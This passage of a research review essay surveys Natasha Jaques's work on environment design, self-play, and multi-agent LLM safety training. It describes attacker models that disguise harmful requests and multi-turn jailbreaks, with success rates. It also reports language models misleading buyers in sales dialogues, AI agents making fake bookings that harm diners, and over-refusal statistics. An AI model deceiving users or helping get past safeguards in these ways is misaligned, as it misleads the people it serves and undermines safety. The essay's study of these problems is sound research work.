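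Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a method called PAIRED that adds a second agent, the antagonist. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing walls and a goal on a grid, and both agents attempt it. The adversary and the antagonist then earn the regret,

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{learner}),$$

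where $U$ is an agent's total reward, and the learner earns the negative of this. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the learner 0.3, the regret is 0.5. In an impossible environment both score 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing. It also gains nothing from an environment that both agents solve equally well.

The difficulty then rises with the learner's ability, as long as faster solutions score higher. Suppose the antagonist scores 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the learner fails both. The short maze gives more regret, so the adversary gets a higher reward for building it. Once the learner can solve short mazes, only harder ones give any regret.

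Dennis and colleagues also proved that the learner's worst-case regret is as low as possible if PAIRED reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist also cannot gain by changing their strategies together. Training is not guaranteed to reach this point.

In 2020, they tested the agents on human-designed mazes that none of them had seen. PAIRED's learners solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Learners trained against a score-minimizing adversary solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze, and those trained on random environments solved neither.

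The method depends on how good the antagonist is. Ideally, regret would compare the learner with the best possible agent, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that the gap between the learner and the antagonist is only a lower bound on that regret. If the antagonist stops improving, the learner soon catches up and the gap disappears. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, addressed this by treating whichever agent did better as the antagonist. Their adversary built practice websites from parts such as forms and navigation bars, and agents trained on them succeeded more than 80% of the time on some unfamiliar tasks.

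Later work still uses regret but finds high-regret environments differently. Some methods store these environments and replay them. ACCEL, as described in *TRACED* (2025), also makes small edits to them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) needed several fixes to make PAIRED perform comparably to these methods. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that replay fails in larger environments because it relies on random generation, so a learned generator like PAIRED's is necessary.

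Regret has also turned out to be a flawed guide for choosing tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites a 2024 result that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a task the agent solves with probability $p$. Learnability is highest for tasks the agent solves half the time. Even with a perfect estimate, an adversary might keep choosing a task where some regret always remains, such as guessing which of two identical doors hides the goal. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed that learning can then stall even though the agent could still improve on other tasks, and they proposed a refinement that keeps it going. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to address a safety problem in which agents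 learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

### Working with people

Self-play means training a model against copies of itself or against itself in another role. It can work badly for cooperation, because two copies may settle on a convention that nobody else knows. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple game in which two players earn points by standing on different green squares. One pair may learn that the red player always goes up, and another that the red player always goes down. Either convention is a Nash equilibrium, so neither copy has a reason to try anything else. But a red player from one pair will clash with a blue player from the other.

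Jaques and her co-authors have tried two ways around this, both in versions of Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and must stay out of each other's way. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues simulated a wide range of partners. As in VPL, an encoder infers a vector, which here describes a player's style in a recorded game. A second network then predicts what a player with that style would do next. The team drew a new vector for each practice game, so the agent trained with new partners, including some whose styles lay between those in the data. The recordings can come from people or from other AI agents. When the team had a few human games, they fine-tuned the model on them and drew vectors close to the human average.

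The team tested the agents with 80 people recruited online, who played one-minute rounds with different agents in random order. In the two hardest kitchens, the version that used human games scored 60% and 43% above the strongest earlier methods. A narrower comparison isolates the effect of the generative model. In the harder kitchen, training directly with one set of simulated partners led to a score of 64, and training with a generative model of the same set led to 88. But the method can't make up for poor data. One set of simulated partners never used tomatoes, and the agent trained on a model of them didn't learn any tomato recipes.

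Jha and colleagues (ICML 2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They trained an agent by self-play across randomly generated layouts, of which their program can produce about $10^{17}$. A habit like "go to the third square from the left" is useless in most of them, so the agent has to learn something more general. On 100 new layouts, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with new partners, even if they had trained with varied or unpredictable partners. The agent trained across kitchens could cooperate.

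This study also tested 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens. The agent had never seen either kitchen, yet its teams scored higher than those of FCP, which had trained there with a population of simulated partners. Its teams scored lower than those of E3T, the best method for a single kitchen, which had also trained there. People still rated the new agent more favorably than E3T on average across seven measures, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. It also bumped into them least often. A version given extra training in the test kitchen had the clearest statistical advantage over E3T in these ratings, but that training made it worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

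The gap between ratings and scores may reflect a real trade-off. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person's inefficient plan will score lower than one that sticks to its own plan. Both studies used short games with online volunteers, so they are better evidence about first encounters than about long working relationships.

### Self-play as training for reasoning

Self-play has a better record in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. An opponent can exploit any fixed habit, so the players have to keep improving. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), on which Jaques is corresponding author, used such games to teach language models to reason. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game, writing out its reasoning before each move. It receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so nobody has to write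 problems or grade answers.

Because some roles in a game are easier than others, the team subtracts the average result for that game and role from each reward. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a draw counts as −0.3 for that player and +0.3 for the second, since the game is zero-sum. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

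The team then tested the models on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before training | Imitating expert games | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker 8B Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
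| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Surprisingly, training on tic-tac-toe and poker helps with mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits that carry over, especially working through a problem case by case. They used GPT-4.1 to look for this habit and found it in 72% of late-training games and 71% of mathematics solutions.

The gains were large only for base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions or reasoning. The last two models in the table already had this training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Before self-play, the base model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe against Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player choosing random moves. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give a usable answer. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because training against a fixed Gemini opponent helped less than self-play, and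 training against an opponent that moved randomly made performance collapse.

Other researchers have started to build on SPIRAL, including in *Stratagem* (2026), but it is less clear whether self-play teaches models anything new. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave self-play models and their base models many attempts at each problem, and found that the self-play models were still limited to what their base models could solve. This suggests that self-play makes correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems a model can solve. The study tested a different method, in which a model invents coding problems and solves them, so the result may not apply to SPIRAL. *SPICE* (2025) tries to bring in new knowledge by having a model write problems based on real documents and then solve them, and reports better results than self-play without documents.

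## Why does she say that AI safety is a multi-agent problem?

More than a billion people use language models every week, and nobody can guarantee that a model won't tell one of them how to build a bomb. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Jaques (2025) blamed this on how developers train models for safety. They attack a fixed version of the model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), then pass the successful attacks to another team, which trains the model to resist them. She argued that this process keeps finding the same few weaknesses and leaves the model vulnerable to attacks that users think of later.

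Jaques made the point more generally in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, an invited talk at ICLR 2026. Safety training treats the user as a static environment, but real users respond to what the model does. She concluded that safer models need a multi-agent framework, in which the model trains with someone who adapts to it.

Jaques's argument covers both attackers looking for a way past the model's safeguards and ordinary people whose beliefs or writing change as they use the model. She traces both problems to the same mistake in training, but the method she presented in these talks was built to deal with attackers.

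The sources consulted contain no statement by Jaques alone on regulation, on when more powerful AI will arrive or on extinction risk. A 2026 position paper she co-wrote discusses regulation. The closest to a statement on extinction risk is a passing remark in the FAR.AI talk that there is currently no way to prevent a "doomsday scenario".

### Training against an attacker that adapts

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Jaques was one of the paper's two senior advisers. The method uses self-play, as SPIRAL did for reasoning, with one language model playing both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder to judge. The defender answers the rewritten request. Each role reasons privately before writing. A separate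 classifier labels the request and the answer as harmful or harmless, and decides whether the defender refused.

The game includes harmless requests because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. Suppose each judgement is worth one point. The defender gets 2 points for refusing a harmful request or safely answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and −2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. The attacker gets the opposite score. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to fix it, and the attacker has to look for another.

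Liu and colleagues applied this to four models that already had standard safety training. Each cell in the table gives the figure before self-play, then the figure after.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain harmful requests | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Successful multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 0.8% → 3.4% | 88% → 62% |
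| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 76% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% | – |

In the FAR.AI talk, Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% matches the Llama model's result on plain harmful requests, which it already refused most of the time. Averaged over nine safety tests, the four models improved by 33% to 45%. The 5% matches the Llama model's result on harmless requests that look harmful, which was the worst result of the four models. On a second test of harmless requests, all four refused less often than before. Both figures are accurate, but Jaques dropped the "up to" when she closed by describing the procedure as "95% safer than RLHF without impacting capabilities". The Llama model also got worse at following instructions.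 Its win rate against GPT-4o fell from 24.7% to 21.4%, while the Qwen models held steady or improved.

Her claim about repetitive attacks has good support. When the team trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Training against an adapting attacker also produced a better defender. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the disguised requests after training on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play, although the two versions did equally well on some other tests.

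The weakest results are on multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker spreads a request over several messages and adjusts to the model's replies. These still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. In the training game, the attacker sends one message and the defender answers once. The defender therefore never practises against someone who adapts during a conversation, though Jaques's argument suggests that it should.

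### Is the result "provably safe"?

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the game's Nash equilibrium. In the idealized game, the defender scores −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal and 0 or more for any other safe answer. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

At equilibrium, no prompt gets a harmful answer. If one did, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Neither player can gain by switching strategy at an equilibrium, so the attacker must already be doing at least this well, which means the defender's score must be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the players couldn't have been at equilibrium.

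The theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, a limitation noted in the paper's appendix. Training didn't reach one, since some attacks in the table still work and none would at equilibrium. The theorem also relies on the reward model to define harm, so it can't rule out harm that the reward model misses. The team did check that the improvements weren't specific to one judge. Success rates also fell on the adaptive attacks, which other models scored, and training with a different classifier gave similar or better results.

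The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. When answers are sampled, the same reasoning shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gave a harmful answer one time in ten and answers worth 0.5 the rest of the time would average 0.35. Such a defender could be part of an equilibrium if some other prompt suited the attacker better.

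Jaques told the FAR.AI audience that the game was "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model", which is reasonable. The abstract of her ICLR talk makes the stronger claim that the procedure "can produce a provably safe LLM", but no model trained so far is provably safe.

### Dropping the zero-sum game

The proof also depends on the attacker gaining exactly what the defender loses. Two groups at Meta have tried multi-agent safety training without that assumption. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, in which an attacker and a defender still learn together but their rewards don't sum to zero. AdvGame also bases rewards on which of two outputs is better instead of scoring each output alone, which they say may make the reward harder to exploit. They report a defender that is both more helpful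 and harder to attack, and an attacker that can test other models. Liu and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to AdvGame, but this matters little in practice because their own training doesn't reach equilibrium either. Liu and colleagues' game also isn't strictly zero-sum, because the attacker earns extra points for keeping the original request's intent.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attacker with a helper. In its method, WaltzRL, one model drafts an answer and a second gives feedback if the draft is unsafe or refuses without good reason. The first model earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the second model's reward is the change in that score, so it gains a point when its advice fixes a bad answer and loses one when it spoils a good answer. Both models stay in use after training,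 so an attack has to get past both.

With WaltzRL, unsafe answers to disguised requests fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on another test fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The disguised requests come from the same dataset as those in the table above, but the results aren't directly comparable because the base models differ and WaltzRL uses a second model to check the answers. WaltzRL trains on prompts from a fixed dataset, with no attacker that learns. This complicates Jaques's argument, because it suggests that training several models together can help a lot even when none of them plays a user who adapts. However, the tests also used fixed prompts, so they don't show how well WaltzRL would resist new kinds of attack.

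### Misleading people in conversation

Ordinary users don't usually try to break a model, but the model may mislead them. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study Jaques co-supervised, measured deception by what the listener ends up believing. A seller who calls a small house "quite spacious" may mislead a buyer without stating anything clearly false.

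The measure, belief misalignment, starts from a list of true-or-false facts $\phi$, such as whether the house has a garage. Another language model estimates how strongly the listener believes each fact before the conversation ($b^0$) and after the speaker's $n$ messages ($b^n$). The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^{n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0} \rVert_1\Big),$$

where each pair of bars adds up the listener's errors over all the facts. If a house has no garage and the buyer's belief in one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the error on that fact grows by 0.4. One weakness is that honest statements can cancel out misleading ones. If the seller also corrects the buyer on two other facts by 0.4 each, the total error falls, and the conversation looks informative overall.

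Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.788. The next strongest measure, which tracks how much beliefs change in either direction, reached 0.738. With so few conversations, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The team had eight models act as a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker and a negotiator, without instructing them to deceive. They report deception in about 26% of turns, and a rate of 43% for models trained with RLHF. These figures appear to come from different measures, so they shouldn't be compared. The 26% matches the average share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive, while the 43% matches the average belief-misalignment score. In the paper's results, the six tuned models average 0.41 on that score and the two untuned ones 0.43, so RLHF made little difference overall.

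The effect of tuning varied by task. It reduced the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 when the model gave nutrition advice, but raised the larger model's from 0.20 to 0.67 when it was selling a house. Telling the larger model to be truthful didn't help, as it then scored 0.75.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used multi-turn RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house-selling task, with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its belief misalignment score was 0.11, which was 77.6% lower than the standard tuned version's 0.49. Its task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Some loss is expected, since an honest seller will persuade fewer buyers to view a bad house. But supervised training on filtered conversations reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better compromise for some uses. The team tested the RL method only on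 this task and scored the model with the same measure used to train it. The listener was a language model with no reason to suspect deception, so this study doesn't include an adapting user either.

### Changing what people write

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 relied on it heavily.

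The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among the 45 people who had no access to the model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%. The team randomized access but not heavy use, and people with no strong opinion may be more likely to let a model write for them. Light users' essays were similar to those written without AI.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. This matters for RLHF because if people approve of text that doesn't sound like them, training on their approval won't correct the problem.

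A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback and each student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

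The team measured these shifts by converting each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers also reflect style, so they can't show how often a model changed a student's argument. All the essays were on one topic, and the models were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

The third part of the study covered peer reviews for ICLR 2026, where a detection tool had classified 21% of reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, each with one human and one AI review. The AI reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. Because both groups reviewed the same papers, the gap can't be explained by AI reviewers getting better ones, but reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient to begin with.

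In the ICLR talk, Jaques attributed the distortion of writing to RLHF that ignores how users change, and suggested that models that adapt to each user might reduce it. The study documents the distortion but doesn't test that explanation. A test would require comparing models trained with and without RLHF, or trying a model that adapts.

### Solipsistic superintelligence

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from chatbots to AI research as a whole in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They call the dominant approach solipsistic because it assumes that the world doesn't respond to the system's policy (exogeneity), that conditions after release match those in training (stationarity), and that the system is the only real actor, while other agents are just patterns to predict (singleton framing).

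In their opening example, three competing AI systems make fake restaurant bookings on a Friday evening in 2027 to secure more tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that doesn't exist. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done what its designers asked.

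Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between a system's performance on historical data and its performance after release the train-test-deploy gap. They argue that improving a system can widen it. If $\theta$ stands for the system's settings, $\pi_j$ for the policy of another actor $j$, and $J$ for performance after release, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \sum_j \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

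The first term is the gain if nobody else reacts, and the sum is the effect of everyone's reactions. If fake bookings would win a system 10 extra tables but the restaurants' response would lose it 12, it ends up 2 tables worse off. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that reactions are strong and harmful. Reactions can also help, for example when users learn to give a model clearer instructions. So whether a more capable system undermines itself has to be checked case by case. The paper's real examples include pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating.

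In the paper, "cooperation" means the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition. The title therefore means only that a superintelligence trained as if it were alone would be unlikely to help this process, not that it would be hostile.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that building a system that predicts how others will react won't be enough. A new system creates situations with no precedent in its data, people may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and there are too many actors to model together. These are serious difficulties, but a system can sometimes account for how people respond to its predictions. For example, a navigation app can predict that drivers will follow its advice and send them down different roads to avoid congestion.

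Their argument from legitimacy is stronger because it would apply even to a perfect predictor. People in a democracy disagree about values, and any objective function favours some values over others. RLHF combines conflicting preferences through an implicit voting rule, which settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. People also need ways to challenge decisions that affect them, even when those decisions are correct.

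AI systems can also change what people want, so they may satisfy people's preferences partly by shaping them. This is also a problem for VPL, which infers a user's preferences from past choices. If the model influenced those choices, fitting them well isn't clear evidence that it is serving the user.

The paper makes three proposals:

- **Dynamic evaluation:** Researchers should test systems among people or agents that adapt to them, instead of on fixed benchmarks. Scores would have to be comparable across systems and across the groups they are tested among, and Trivedi and colleagues say that no current method meets all their requirements.
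- **Institutions:** Developers should design the rules under which AI systems interact, such as bidding and reputation systems in markets for AI agents.
- **Human agency:** Evaluations should track whether people keep the skills to make their own decisions. The paper's example is radiologists who lose the ability to catch errors that the AI also misses.

The sources consulted contain no published replies to the paper, but Trivedi and colleagues answer several objections. One objection is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones, which can collude, deadlock or race to the bottom. They reply that a single system would still interact with people, institutions and other algorithms, so designers can only choose whether to prepare for those interactions. They add that it would also be a single point of failure.

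The first part of the reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that many systems would be as easy to oversee as one. The second part depends on different systems making different mistakes. The writing study found that models from three companies pushed essays in the same direction, so several systems may provide less protection than it seems. The objection depends on having a system that is already well aligned, which is the hard part, and it isn't a reason to avoid testing that system among people and agents that adapt.

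Trivedi and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI systems only need to comply with existing laws and institutions, arguing that a capable system can find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. They see regulation as a tool for managing many actors at once, but argue that AI developers, like carmakers, should also have to build safety into the design.

Trivedi and colleagues say that the classic worry about a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal "has merit". However, they call it unhelpful to frame alignment as getting the objective right, because systems that each meet their specification can still do harm together. The restaurant example supports their claim about combined harm, but "unhelpful" goes too far. Jaques's own self-play method uses a reward model to judge what counts as harmful, and if that objective is wrong, training against an adapting opponent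 will teach the defender to meet the wrong standard.
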